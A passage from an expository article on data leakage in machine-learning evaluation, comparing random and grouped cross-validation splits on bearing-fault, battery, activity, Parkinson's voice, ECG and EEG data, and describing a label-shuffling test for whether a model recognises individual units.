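| Nearest neighbours | 0.993 | 0.307 | 0.371 | 0.314 |

On CWRU, every method is nearly perfect on the new load but poor on the new fault size, where two of the four score below the roughly 0.33 expected from guessing among three equally common classes. Neural networks do little better. The best one for each test averages 1.000 on the new load and 0.512 on the new fault size.

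On Paderborn, a new operating condition is hard even when the bearings are familiar, and logistic regression does worse on it than on new bearings. A likely reason is the large change in speed. The Paderborn models are trained at 1,500 revolutions per minute and tested at 900, a drop of 40%. On CWRU, the training speeds are 1,797, 1,772 and 1,750 revolutions per minute and the test speed is 1,730, only about 1% below the nearest training speed. A condition-wise split can therefore be a demanding test even though it leaks the identity of the bearing, so a low score doesn't show that there was no leak.

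The tests in these comparisons differ in more than how the data were split. The CWRU test on a new load has four classes, including healthy bearings, while the test on a new fault size has three. The fault-size test also requires a model trained on faults of 7 and 14 mils to recognise faults of 21 mils, so the test bearings are more badly damaged as well as new. The results in the last column depend on just four test bearings, one for each class.

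### Battery cells

Rechargeable batteries lose capacity as they age, and their *state of health* is the share of the original capacity that remains. A model that estimates it has to work on cells that nobody has tested to the end of their lives. *Charging Phase Health Indicators for Battery State-of-Health Estimation* (2026) compares two ways of validating such models on four cells. The inputs describe how a cell charges, for example how long it spends in the final, constant-voltage phase. In the first test, five-fold cross-validation mixes measurements from all four cells. In the second, the models train on three cells and are tested on the fourth, and each cell takes a turn as the test set.

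The root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error) was about 119% higher on average when the test cell was not in the training data. For one model, it rose from 2.12 to 5.08.

Each cell has many different labels because its health declines over time, but a model that can identify the cell can still correct for errors specific to it. On the held-out cells, part of the error was a constant offset. The estimates were off by an average of 2.61 percentage points in one direction for cell B0007 and 2.55 in the other for B0006. For B0007, the offset was larger than the standard deviation of the errors around it, which was 2.30 points. A model trained on other measurements from the same cell could have learned to remove much of the offset.

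The study gives three likely reasons for the gap. Cells differ because of manufacturing tolerances and slightly different ageing, the inputs have a different distribution in each cell, and three training cells provide little variety. For example, the length of the constant-voltage phase had a standard deviation of 2,014 seconds in B0006, against 554 to 945 seconds in the other three cells. The small number of training cells is a separate problem from leakage and applies to most of the experiments described here.

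### Body movement

Saeb and colleagues made an early and influential comparison on data from people, using smartphone recordings of six everyday activities. The 30 people contributed 10,299 records, or about 343 each. Each record describes 2.56 seconds of movement with 561 features. Saeb and colleagues trained a random forest of 50 trees, varying the number of people and the number of folds, each set to 2, 10 or 30. They repeated the training 100 times with newly drawn people and folds.

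Under the random split, the forest got about 2% of the records wrong, and this hardly changed with the number of people or folds. Under the grouped split, the error was 27% with two people and two folds, where the forest was trained on one person and tested on the other. The error fell to 9% with 30 people, and levelled off at around 7% with 30 folds, where the forest was trained on 29 people and tested on the remaining one.

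A forest trained on one person's data is much worse at recognising a new person's activities than one trained on data from 29 people. The random split gave the same 2% for two people as for 30, so a researcher who relied on it to plan a study would see no reason to recruit more.

Dehghani, Glatard and Shihab (2019), in *Subject Cross Validation in Human Activity Recognition*, found that the gap also depends on the classifier. Their data came from 17 people who wore nine motion sensors while doing 33 fitness exercises. They tested four classifiers using ten-fold cross-validation with a random split and cross-validation that left out one person at a time. They measured performance with F1 pooled over all classes, which equals accuracy when each sample has exactly one label.

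The nearest-neighbour classifier's highest score was 0.99 under a random split and 0.89 under the grouped split. The decision tree's highest score was 0.93 under a random split and 0.85 under the grouped split. On average, the grouped split lowered the scores of these two classifiers by about 10%. The other two, naive Bayes and nearest centroid, scored about the same under both splits.

This near-absence of a gap fits the explanation from the four walkers. A nearest-centroid classifier stores one average point for each exercise and gives a test sample the label of the closest one, so it can't store how each of the 17 people does a push or a jump. Naive Bayes usually keeps little more than an average and a spread for each feature and exercise. These two classifiers couldn't benefit from the leak, but they were also weaker. With the richest set of features, they averaged 0.66 under the random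 split, while the two flexible classifiers averaged 0.90. The flexible classifiers also stayed ahead when the test person was new, so here the leak exaggerated their lead without reversing the order.

Overlapping windows made the leak worse. In a second pair of experiments, Dehghani and colleagues started a new window every 0.2 seconds, so each five-second window shared 4.8 seconds with the one before. This raised the random-split scores of the nearest-neighbour classifier and the decision tree by about 10% on average but did not improve their scores on new people, and the gap between random-split and new-person scores for these two classifiers grew to 16%.

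Leakage also changed which window length scored best. Without overlap, both classifiers did best with the shortest windows, of a quarter of a second. With overlap and a random split, their scores rose with window length. At this spacing, a quarter-second window shares only 20% of its data with its neighbour, while a seven-second window shares 97%, so longer windows leak more. This trend disappeared under the grouped split. A researcher who tuned window length on the random-split scores would have chosen long windows and used more computation for no good reason.

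### Voices of people with Parkinson's disease

In diagnosis studies, unlike in the activity data, each person normally has one label. Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, measured the gap between random and grouped splits on a well-known set of voice recordings from 32 people, 24 with Parkinson's disease and 8 without. Each person held a vowel six or seven times, giving 195 recordings, each with 22 acoustic features. The main model was a logistic regression with an elastic-net penalty, which shrinks the weights and sets some to zero.

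In their main comparison, Datta and Miranda Soberanis report an AUROC of 0.892 under the random split and 0.780 under the grouped one. But the random version also held out 30% of the recordings and weighted all errors equally, while the grouped version used five folds and gave extra weight to errors on the smaller class. They therefore ran a second comparison in which only the grouping changed, with five folds, the same weighting and ten reshuffles on both sides. The random split again gave 0.892, but the grouped split gave 0.693.

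This is among the best-controlled comparisons of whole splits, and the gap nearly doubled, from 0.112 to 0.200. With eight healthy people in the data, the results depend heavily on who lands in which fold and how one combines the folds. The 0.693 comes from ranking all the held-out recordings together. Computing the AUROC within each fold and averaging gives 0.899 and 0.723 for the two figures. Either way, a score around 0.7 is well above guessing, so the voice does contain some information about the disease. Datta and Miranda Soberanis call the published result inflated rather than spurious, which seems right.

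Their second dataset has many more recordings per person. It contains 5,875 voice recordings from 42 people, all with Parkinson's disease, who tested themselves at home. The task is to predict the severity of the disease as a number on a standard rating scale, from 16 acoustic features plus age and sex. The score is $R^2$, which compares the model with a rule that always predicts the average:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}.$$

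Here $y_i$ is the true severity, $\hat y_i$ is the prediction and $\bar y$ is the average true severity. A perfect model has an $R^2$ of 1. A model that does only as well as always predicting the average has an $R^2$ of 0, and a worse model has a negative $R^2$.

A linear model with the same kind of penalty had an $R^2$ of 0.105 under the random split and −0.037 under the grouped split. Across five ways of grouping the patients, its predictions for new patients missed by 9.12 points on average, compared with 8.91 for always predicting the training average. The gap in $R^2$ looks modest, but it changes the practical conclusion, because the random split suggested that the model had a weak ability to predict severity from voice and the grouped split showed none.

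To find out what the model relied on, Datta and Miranda Soberanis divided each prediction among the features. Age had the largest share. Because age differs between patients but hardly changes within one, they take this as a sign that the model under the random split had mostly learned who each patient was. Similarly, in simulations by Hornung and colleagues, a feature that was constant within each unit widened the gap.

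The inference is plausible but slightly too strong. They applied the method to the model from the grouped split, and age might have some true relation to severity. A linear model also has only one weight for age, so it can't store a separate answer for each of 42 patients as a random forest can. It probably benefits from the leak because, with 18 features and only 42 people, it can fit its weights to chance correlations with severity in this group. Those correlations still hold for other recordings of the same people, so they help under a random split, but they fail on anyone else.

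They also trained a random forest, in case the linear model was too simple to do well on new people. On the voice data, the forest scored 0.829 under the grouped split, compared with 0.780 for the linear model, so it recovered part of the loss. On severity it did much worse, with an $R^2$ of −0.483, meaning its squared error was about 48% larger than that of the constant guess. They did not report forest scores under the random split, so the size of its gap is unknown. Given how much the flexible classifiers gained in the fitness data, it could well be larger than the linear model's.

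### Heartbeats and brain signals

The largest drop comes from electrocardiograms. *DeepArrhythmia* (2026) tests Limam and Precioso's 2017 neural network on MIT-BIH, a standard database of heart recordings in which every beat is labeled. Under a random split of the beats, the network found 90.0% of the supraventricular ectopic beats, early beats that start above the heart's main chambers. When the training data included no beats from the test patients, it found 9.7%. For fusion beats, in which a normal and an abnormal beat merge, the figures were 87.5% and 0.5%.

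A network that finds one fusion beat in 200 is not useful for detecting them, though it seemed to detect them well under the random split. These are recall figures for two types of beat, and overall accuracy may have fallen much less, since a network can get common beats right and still miss these. A leak should also help most with rare beats. If a few patients supply most of the fusion beats, a random split lets the network learn what fusion beats look like in the same patients it is tested on, while a split by patient may leave it with hardly any useful examples.

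*Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (2026), a survey of deep-learning methods for EEG (recordings of brain waves), describes studies of disease in which accuracy dropped from above 95% to about 60% when the models were tested on people who were not in the training data. The survey attributes the drop to identity confounding, since EEG signals contain strong personal signatures.

A drop of this size is easy to reproduce with artificial data. Baygin and colleagues use an example of 600 simulated epochs, each with 64 features, from 30 people. Ten-fold cross-validation on shuffled epochs gave 18 errors, an accuracy of 97.0%. Leaving out one person at a time gave 174 errors, an accuracy of 71.0%, and accuracy for individual held-out people ranged from 50% to 95%. Because the data are simulated, the 26-point gap does not show how large the effect is in real EEG.

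*CoupleFlow* (2026) separates two kinds of overlap in real EEG. The task is to identify which of several competing voices a listener is attending to from their brain signals. Each trial is a continuous stretch of listening, which researchers cut into short windows. The relevant unit here is the trial, not the person, and having windows from one trial in both the training and test sets is segment-level leakage.

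Accuracy was 16.7 to 31.5 points too high when every trial had windows in both the training and test sets. One of the splits that leaked this way used the last 10% of each trial as the test set. This avoids mixing test windows among the training windows, but the model has still trained on the first 90% of the same trial.

The training and test sets also overlapped in the stories that people heard. The researchers held out whole trials but let the same stories occur in both sets, as most earlier work had done. They then retrained every model on two datasets with the stories kept apart as well. Sharing stories had raised accuracy by at most 2.0 points, less than sharing trials had. Some kinds of overlap can therefore have little effect on the score, and it takes an experiment to find out which kinds matter.

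### The training data change too

All these comparisons share a weakness, because switching from a random split to a grouped one changes the training set as well as the test set. With a random split, the model normally trains on samples from every unit, whereas with a grouped split it trains only on units that aren't in the test set. A model trained on fewer bearings may do worse on a new bearing for that reason alone, so part of the drop in performance may have nothing to do with recognising units.

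The two effects are easy to write down. Let $R_{\text{known}}(m)$ and $R_{\text{new}}(m)$ be the error rates on known and new units for a model with $m$ training units. If the dataset has $m$ units and the grouped split holds out $h$ of them, the measured gap is

$$R_{\text{new}}(m-h) - R_{\text{known}}(m) = \underbrace{R_{\text{new}}(m) - R_{\text{known}}(m)}_{\text{leakage}} + \underbrace{R_{\text{new}}(m-h) - R_{\text{new}}(m)}_{\text{less varied training}}.$$

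The difference in measured error between a grouped split and a random split has two parts. The first is the error that the random split hides. The second is the additional error from training on fewer units, which would exist even if no model could identify which unit a sample came from.

How much the second part matters depends on how many units the grouped split removes from the training data and how much the model would improve with additional units. The table gives the number of units in the training data for each comparison that reports enough to calculate it.

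| Data | Units in training, random split | Units in training, grouped split | Score, random split | Score, grouped split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday activities, 2 people | 2 | 1 | 2% error | 27% error |
| Everyday activities, 30 people, 2 folds | 30 | 15 | 2% error | 9% error |
| Everyday activities, 30 people, 30 folds | 30 | 29 | 2% error | 7% error |
| Fitness exercises, nearest neighbours | 17 | 16 | F1 0.99 | F1 0.89 |
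| Simulated EEG | 30 | 29 | 97.0% accuracy | 71.0% accuracy |
| Parkinson's voice recordings | 32 | about 26 | AUROC 0.892 | AUROC 0.693 |
| Parkinson's severity | 42 | about 34 | $R^2$ 0.105 | $R^2$ −0.037 |
| Battery cells, one model | 4 | 3 | error 2.12 | error 5.08 |

The everyday-activities data come closest to separating the two parts, because Saeb and colleagues varied the number of people they trained on. Training on 29 people instead of 15 lowered the error on new people from 9% to 7%. Adding a 30th person would presumably lower it by a small fraction of a point, so nearly all of the five-point gap in the third row is due to leakage.

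With two people, the gap is 25 points, the largest in the activity data and the hardest to interpret, because nobody measured the error on a new person after training on two. That error should lie between the 27% for one training person and the 9% for fifteen. Leakage could therefore account for 7 to 25 of the points, and the lack of variety for up to 18.

In the fitness exercises and the simulated EEG, the grouped split removes only one person at a time from the training data. Adding a 17th person is unlikely to raise F1 by ten points, or adding a 30th to raise accuracy by 26 points, so leakage must explain most of those gaps. The nearest-centroid and naive Bayes classifiers also trained without that person, and their scores barely changed. This is weaker evidence that one person matters little, because such simple classifiers may need less varied training data.

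The objection is strong for the batteries. There were only four cells, so training on the fourth could have made a considerable difference. The objection also applies to the bearings, where the number of units in each class often matters more than the total. Matania and colleagues left out only one fault at a time, but if CWRU has four faults of each type, the models had three examples of the omitted fault's type instead of four. In the Parkinson's voice data, a fold removes only one or two healthy people, but there are just eight in total.

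Vieira and colleagues object that the earlier bearing studies, particularly the one by Wheat and colleagues, compared models trained on different data. The run-to-run, day-to-day and part-to-part splits each produce a different training set, and it is hard to tell which is the most varied. The part-to-part models may therefore have done badly because they learned from a less varied set of bearings.

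Despite this argument, the random split still estimates $R_{\text{known}}(m)$, not $R_{\text{new}}(m)$. The grouped split errs in the opposite direction if an engineer later trains the final model on all the bearings, because it tests models trained on fewer bearings. It remains uncertain how much of a published drop is due to leakage. Vieira and colleagues settle this by training one model and testing it both on bearings from its training data and on new ones.

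## Experiments that change only the test set

Differences in training cannot explain a gap between two scores of the same trained model. Vieira and colleagues use this to avoid the problem they saw in earlier bearing studies. They train a model on some of the bearings and then give it several tests. One test uses recordings from bearings outside the training set, and the others use new samples from the training bearings. If the dataset has $m$ bearings and the researchers hold out $h$ of them, the difference in error rate is

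$$R_{\text{new}}(m-h) - R_{\text{known}}(m-h).$$

Both terms describe a model trained on the same $m-h$ bearings, so the part of the gap that came from less varied training disappears.

Vieira and colleagues train WDCNN, a convolutional neural network. This kind of network slides small filters along a signal and learns which shapes to look for. The filters in WDCNN's first layer are unusually wide. The network is trained on three versions of the data: the raw vibration (time input), the result of frequency analysis (frequency input), and the result of envelope analysis (envelope input). They did not tune the network's settings for these experiments.

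### One model, several tests

On the Ottawa dataset, Vieira and colleagues train the network on the first eight seconds of each ten-second recording of the training bearings, using only recordings from the healthy and developing-fault stages. To test for segment-level leakage, they use the last two seconds of those recordings. To test for unit-level leakage, they start with the test set of new bearings and replace recordings of the full fault with ones from the training bearings.

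On the Paderborn dataset, the network trains on three of the four operating conditions, 15 of the 20 repetitions, and the first three seconds of each four-second recording. That leaves three kinds of unused data from the same bearings: the fourth operating condition, five repetitions under the three training conditions, and the last second of each training recording.

The CWRU experiment is much smaller. Vieira and colleagues sort the recordings of faulty drive-end bearings into 12 groups, one for each combination of four loads and three fault sizes. Each group has three recordings, one per fault type. They train the network on a single group, then test it on the same three bearings at the other loads and on the eight groups with other fault sizes, which contain different bearings. They leave out healthy bearings because CWRU has only one pair.

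The table gives the macro AUROC in percent, so guessing scores 50 and a perfect ranking scores 100. Each figure is an average followed by the standard deviation, calculated over ten splits for Ottawa and Paderborn and over the 12 groups for CWRU.

| Dataset and input | New bearings | Known bearings, new condition or fault stage | Known bearings, new repetition | Later part of the training recordings |
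|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa, time | 86.4 ± 7.2 | 89.8 ± 5.1 | – | 99.9 ± 0.1 |
| Ottawa, frequency | 89.4 ± 6.7 | 94.4 ± 3.7 | – | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
| Ottawa, envelope | 85.9 ± 7.8 | 93.7 ± 4.4 | – | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
| Paderborn, time | 54.2 ± 19.1 | 84.8 ± 17.5 | 99.7 ± 0.8 | 99.7 ± 0.7 |
| Paderborn, frequency | 59.7 ± 15.1 | 90.2 ± 12.5 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
| Paderborn, envelope | 74.2 ± 8.5 | 84.5 ± 20.2 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
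| CWRU, time | 63.2 ± 10.8 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | – | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
| CWRU, frequency | 64.3 ± 9.3 | 100.0 ± 0.1 | – | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
| CWRU, envelope | 63.9 ± 9.3 | 99.8 ± 0.5 | – | 100.0 ± 0.0 |

In every row, the score on new bearings is the lowest. On Paderborn with the frequency input, the same network ranks samples perfectly if they come from another repetition, but only a little better than chance if they come from another bearing. Keeping whole recordings together does not prevent leakage there, because the network does as well on a new repetition as on the last second of a recording it has trained on.

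With the time input, scores on new Paderborn bearings average 54.2, with a standard deviation of 19.1. A spread that wide around an average that low is possible only if some scores are below 50, so the network must have done worse than guessing in some splits. That can happen when a new bearing resembles a known bearing from a different class and the model gives it that bearing's label, as the nearest-neighbour classifier did with the four walkers.

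Leakage also hides which input is best. On new Paderborn bearings, the envelope input scores 14 points higher than the frequency input. Vieira and colleagues found a similar lead, 79.6 to 63.9, in a separate evaluation over 100 splits by bearing. On known bearings under a new condition, the frequency input comes first and the envelope input last. With new repetitions, all three inputs score practically perfectly. A researcher who chose the input using a condition-wise split would therefore choose the frequency input, which does considerably worse on new bearings. The simulation with 48 bearings showed the same kind of reversal, but these results come from real recordings.

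### Why sharing bearings matters less on Ottawa

Sharing bearings between the training and test sets raises the score by 3 to 8 points on Ottawa, compared with 10 to 31 on Paderborn under a new condition and about 36 on CWRU. The labels are probably the main reason for the smaller increase on Ottawa. Recognising a Paderborn bearing reveals its label, but every bearing in the Ottawa training data appears once as healthy and once with a developing fault, so recognising the bearing doesn't reveal which of the two a sample is.

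Recognising the bearing still helps a little. If a bearing appears in the training data only as healthy or with an inner-race fault, a network that recognises it can rule out outer-race, ball and cage faults. The full fault may also sound more like the developing fault in the same bearing than like a fault in a different one.

The test set also dilutes the effect, because only recordings of the full fault come from known bearings, and these make up at most a third of it. The AUROC for inner-race faults compares every sample that has such a fault with every sample that doesn't. If the researchers replaced all the recordings of the full fault, then half of the samples with an inner-race fault and 30% of the others come from known bearings. In 35% of the comparisons (0.5 × 0.7), both samples come from new bearings, so leakage can't affect the result. A test made up entirely of known bearings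 might have shown a larger effect.

A third possibility is that Ottawa scores have less room to rise, because they are already between 86 and 89 on new bearings. Dividing the rise by the gap to a perfect score adjusts for this. Sharing bearings closes 25% to 55% of the gap on Ottawa, 40% to 76% on Paderborn under a new condition, and more than 99% on CWRU. The ranges for Ottawa and Paderborn overlap, but Ottawa's percentage is lower for two of the three inputs, so the lack of room is not the whole explanation.

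The datasets being compared still differ in many ways. To test the explanation about labels directly, someone could retrain the network on Ottawa without the healthy recordings, which would leave each bearing with one label. If the explanation is right, sharing bearings between the training and test sets should then raise the score by more.

None of this protects against segment-level leakage, which raises the Ottawa scores to almost exactly 100. Each Ottawa recording has one label, even though each bearing has several, so a network can predict the label by recognising the recording.

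### New bearings also have new faults

On CWRU, every test bearing outside the training group also has a different fault size, so a network trained on 7-mil pits has to diagnose 14- and 21-mil pits. It might fail because it has learned the vibrations of three particular bearings, or because a larger pit makes a different vibration. Most of the new bearings also run at a different load, but the load can't explain much of the failure, since the network is almost perfect when only the load changes.

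These two causes are hard to separate with the CWRU data. For a given fault type and size, the dataset normally has one bearing at each end of the motor. Testing on the bearing at the other end would keep the fault size constant but change the bearing's place in the machine and the sensor next to it.

Vieira and colleagues also tested one of the networks on each fault type separately. They trained it with the time input on the group with 7-mil faults at the lowest load. It ranked every fault type perfectly on the same bearings at other loads. On other bearings, its AUROC was 94.8% for inner-race faults, 78.7% for ball faults and 53.9% for outer-race faults. What it learned about inner-race faults therefore carried over quite well to other bearings, but hardly anything it learned about outer-race faults did.

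For each fault type, they then took the 15 internal features with the most weight in the decision and compared their values across all 36 recordings. Recordings of one bearing produced nearly the same pattern at every load. Other bearings with inner-race and outer-race faults produced inconsistent values for the features meant to indicate those faults. The features for ball faults were more consistent from bearing to bearing, but some bearings with other faults triggered them too.

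Vieira and colleagues conclude that the network tends to memorise the signal of individual bearings. The patterns fit that conclusion, but they would look much the same if the network had learned the signal typical of a 7-mil pit. Under either explanation, the features are poor indicators of faults in general.

Paderborn has a milder version of this problem, because no two naturally damaged bearings have the same damage. Lessmeier and colleagues describe the damage to each one. All six bearings with inner-ring damage that Vieira's team used have pitting, where metal fatigue breaks small pieces out of the surface. Of the five with outer-ring damage, three have pitting and two have dents from debris. There are ten ways to put three of these five in training and two in the test. In one of the ten, all the outer-ring damage in training is pitting and all the outer-ring damage in the test is dents.

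This may be why the outer ring was harder in the evaluation over 100 splits. With the envelope input, the average AUROC was about 90% for inner-ring damage and 69% for outer-ring damage, and the outer-ring scores varied more. Some of the gap between known and new Paderborn bearings therefore probably comes from unfamiliar damage, though the experiments do not show how much.

The next fault a maintenance engineer meets will be in a different bearing and will also have a different shape and size, so a test that changes both the bearing and the fault is closer to practice than one that changes neither. Changing both at once is a problem only for someone who wants to know how much of the gap in test scores comes from the model recognising individual bearings.

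### What the spread between splits allows

The standard deviations in the table are large, and on Ottawa they are about as large as the effect of sharing bearings, or larger. Sharing bearings raises the Ottawa score by 3.4 points with the time input, 5.1 with the frequency input and 7.8 with the envelope input. With the time input, the scores on new bearings have a standard deviation of 7.2 points. If the scores in the two tests were independent, the standard errors of the three rises would be about 2.8, 2.4 and 2.8 points. By this rough measure, the smallest rise could easily be chance and the largest probably isn't.

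The two scores in each pair aren't independent, because they come from the same network. Comparing scores within pairs could be more precise, since a network that does well in one test may also do well in the other. But the ten splits reshuffle the same 20 bearings, so they contain less information than ten separate experiments would.

The same caution applies to the very small p-values for CWRU. Vieira and colleagues compared the two scores of each network with a paired t-test. For the time input, the probability of a gap this large would be about 7 in 100 million if leakage made no difference. The test treats the 12 networks as independent, but the 12 groups contain only nine bearings. For each fault size, the four groups contain the same three bearings, so there are closer to three independent training sets than 12. The averages of 63 and 100 leave little doubt about the direction of the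 effect, but the p-value greatly overstates how precisely its size is known.

For Paderborn, the least certain result is the envelope input under a new condition, where the average rises by 10.3 points and the standard deviation is 20.2. The change of speed may be responsible. Three of the conditions run at 1,500 revolutions per minute (rpm) and one at 900, which changes the impact rates that the envelope input is meant to show. If the network did no better than chance at 900 rpm and scored about 96 under each of the other three conditions, the average would be 84.5 and the standard deviation about 20. These match the published figures, though other patterns could produce them too.

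If so, a condition-wise split raises the network's score by letting it recognise bearings from training, and lowers the score by changing the speed. These effects partly cancel in the average, and the result does not estimate performance on new bearings at any speed.

The large gaps remain credible despite these objections. On Paderborn, scores are 26 to 45 points higher when the test set contains a new repetition than when it contains a new bearing, and on CWRU every score with leakage is close to 100. Segment-level leakage also produces near-perfect scores on all three datasets, whether or not a bearing has several labels. The experiments give much weaker evidence for any specific number of points as the effect of recognising a bearing, and for any effect at all on Ottawa with the time input.

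The size of a gap also depends on the network and training set. The CWRU networks trained on three bearings, far fewer than most researchers would use. Vieira and colleagues trained on 12 faulty bearings from both ends of the motor in their evaluation over many splits, and included healthy signals. A random forest with hand-made features scored 85.1 on new bearings, against 74.5 for the best version of WDCNN. Scores cannot exceed 100, so leakage could have inflated the random forest's result by at most 15 points, less than half the gap for the networks trained on three bearings.

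### High scores on new Paderborn bearings

The strongest evidence against a large gap on Paderborn comes from the dataset's creators, Lessmeier and colleagues. They used five healthy bearings, five with natural outer-ring damage and five with natural inner-ring damage. They describe training on three bearings of each class and testing on the other two, in ten combinations. Their results on vibration data differ greatly between methods.

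| Method | Accuracy on vibration data |
|---|---|
| Single decision tree | 98.3% |
| Random forest | 98.3% |
| Majority vote of all seven methods | 98.3% |
| Boosted trees | 83.3% |
| Support vector machine | 75.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 62.5% |
| Extreme learning machine | 60.8% |
| Neural network | 44.2% |

An extreme learning machine is a neural network in which only the last layer is trained. Guessing would give 33% accuracy. Lessmeier and colleagues suspect that some methods overfitted, and say they did not tune the neural network.

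Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce results as high as the 98.3%. Their own random forest had a macro AUROC of 69.8 on new Paderborn bearings, with a standard deviation of 15.7. AUROC and accuracy are different measures, but a classifier with 98.3% accuracy on three equally common classes must separate them almost perfectly, and one with a macro AUROC of 69.8 separates them much less well.

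The original experiment shows no obvious leakage of bearings between the training and test sets. The published table of correct and incorrect classifications covers 1,200 test results, 400 per class. Divided over ten combinations with two test bearings per class, that is 20 results per bearing, which matches the number of recordings of each bearing under one operating condition. The count is therefore consistent with a split by bearing in which each whole recording is one sample.

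The choice of inputs could have leaked something. Lessmeier and colleagues computed 23 features from each signal and kept 15 of them for the vibration data. They scored feature $j$ by its average squared distance from the class averages,

$$d_j = \frac{1}{nN_c^2}\sum_{k=1}^{N_c}\sum_{c=1}^{N_c}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_{ijk}-m_{jc})^2,$$

where $N_c$ is the number of classes, $n$ the number of samples in each, $x_{ijk}$ the feature's value in sample $i$ of class $k$, and $m_{jc}$ its average in class $c$. They kept features with at least 70% of the highest score, a threshold that they say gave the best results. If they used the test bearings to compute the scores or choose the threshold, the test was not fully independent.

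This is unlikely to explain 98.3% on its own. The formula equals the average variance within the classes plus twice the variance of the class averages, so it favours any feature that varies a lot, even one that doesn't separate the classes. It also removed only eight of the 23 features, and the other methods used the same remaining 15 and did much worse.

The set-ups differ in ways that could matter more. Vieira's team used all four operating conditions, one-second segments and two additional bearings. Their random forest used five simple measures of the signal's size and shape, and the strength of the envelope at the fault frequencies. The 23 original features include some from wavelet analysis, which tracks how the strength of different frequencies changes over time. A single decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold, so its score of 98.3% suggests that a few of the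 features separate the classes by themselves. If those are wavelet features, Vieira's team did not include them in their random forest.

The published accuracies also have an odd pattern. With 1,200 test results, an accuracy could be any multiple of 1/1,200, but all 16 accuracies that Lessmeier and colleagues give for this experiment (eight from vibration and eight from the motor's electric current) match multiples of 1/120 after rounding. All the counts in the two tables of right and wrong answers are multiples of ten. Ten different combinations of bearings would hardly produce this pattern for so many methods.

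The pattern is what one would expect if a single test on 120 recordings had been counted ten times. The 98.3% would then mean two errors in 120 recordings from six test bearings. With a standard deviation of 15.7 points between splits, a favourable choice of those six bearings could explain much of the disagreement. This is an inference from the published figures, and the description of the experiment does not confirm it.

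Other tests on new Paderborn bearings gave lower scores. When Lessmeier and colleagues trained on artificial damage and tested on natural damage, their best result on vibration data was 75.0%. Adding the bearings with damage in both rings to the main experiment lowered the best accuracy from 98.3% to 91.3%. Both tests are harder than the one that gave 98.3%, so the lower scores do not contradict that result, but they show that a high score on some new Paderborn bearings may not extend to others.

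The two later works with strong results, both by largely the same team, combine several sources of information. They are *Novel Three-Stage Feature Fusion Method of Multimodal Data for Bearing Fault Diagnosis* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) and *Attention-Based Bilinear Feature Fusion Method for Bearing Fault Diagnosis* (2023). The second reports an accuracy of up to 99.86% on Paderborn from features of different signals, but a best result is weak evidence of the average over many choices of test bearings. Still, extra signals could give a real advantage over vibration alone. In the original experiment, the majority vote reached 93.3% from the motor current without vibration data.

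A researcher could settle the disagreement fairly easily by computing the original 23 features, choosing among them using only the training bearings, and running a random forest on every possible split. There are 1,000 splits, because each of the three classes has ten ways to choose three training bearings out of five. If the average accuracy stayed near 98%, leakage could add at most about two points to that method, and WDCNN's gap of 26 to 45 points would reflect a poor choice of model and inputs more than a property of the Paderborn data.

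## A permutation test for recognition of the unit

A new bearing normally also has a new fault, so a low score on new bearings doesn't show how much a model relied on recognising the old ones. A more direct check is to give the units labels unrelated to their real condition. If a model trained on these labels still predicts them well, it can be using little except the identity of the units.

In *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (2019), Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues turned this idea into a test for medical data. The test uses real recordings, so it avoids the assumption about the strength of personal signatures that Saeb and colleagues made in their simulation. It was partly a reply to Little's suggestion that underfitting, rather than recognition, might explain the gap between random and grouped splits.

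### Shuffling labels between people

The test needs data in which each person has one label. The procedure is as follows.

1. Split the samples at random into a training set and a test set, and keep this split throughout.
2. Shuffle the labels between people. Each person gets one label, which applies to all of that person's samples in both sets.
3. Train the classifier on the training samples with their shuffled labels.
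4. Score it on the test samples against their shuffled labels.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, for example 1,000.
6. Train and score the classifier with the real labels on the same split.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues illustrate this with eight people who each contribute two records, one to the training set and one to the test set. The table shows one of their shuffles.

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
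|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real label | ill | ill | ill | ill | healthy | healthy | healthy | healthy |
| Shuffled label, both records | ill | healthy | healthy | ill | ill | healthy | healthy | ill |

Suppose a nearest-neighbour classifier always matches a test record to the same person's training record. It then labels person 2 "healthy" and person 5 "ill", and gets all eight test records right. A classifier that used only each person's true disease status would do no better than guessing, because two of the four patients and two of the four healthy people now have the label "ill".

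The shuffle must give both of a person's records the same label. Shuffling the 16 labels separately could give them different labels, and recognising the person would then no longer help the classifier. The shuffled scores would centre on 0.5 even if the classifier recognised everybody, so a real score above them could come from the disease, from recognition or from both.

### Reading the shuffled scores

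The centre of the shuffled scores measures identity confounding. An AUROC near 0.5 means the classifier gains nothing from recognising people, and one near 1 means recognition alone is enough for an almost perfect score.

The position of the real score among the shuffled ones shows whether the classifier has learned anything more. If $m_{\text{real}}$ is the real score and $m_1,\dots,m_B$ are the scores from $B$ shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffles that do at least as well:

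$$p = \frac{\#\{b : m_b \ge m_{\text{real}}\}}{B}.$$

If the real score falls in the middle of the shuffled ones, the real patients are no easier to learn as a group than any arbitrary set of people. If it falls in the upper tail, the patients have something in common that the classifier can use, though not necessarily the disease. For example, the classifier could use age if the patients were older than the healthy people, which is why the researchers matched the two groups by age in their main dataset.

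An earlier version of the work, *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2017), tries the test on simulated data from 20 people. In one simulation, the disease had no effect, but each person's successive records resembled one another. A random forest had an AUROC of 0.80 under a random split, which would suggest that it could detect the disease. But the shuffled scores had a median of 0.77, and 30% of them were at least as high as the real score. With a disease effect added, the real score rose to 0.97, and none of the 10,000 shuffles reached it. Recognition also raised the shuffled scores when people differed only in their average feature values, or only in how widely those values varied.

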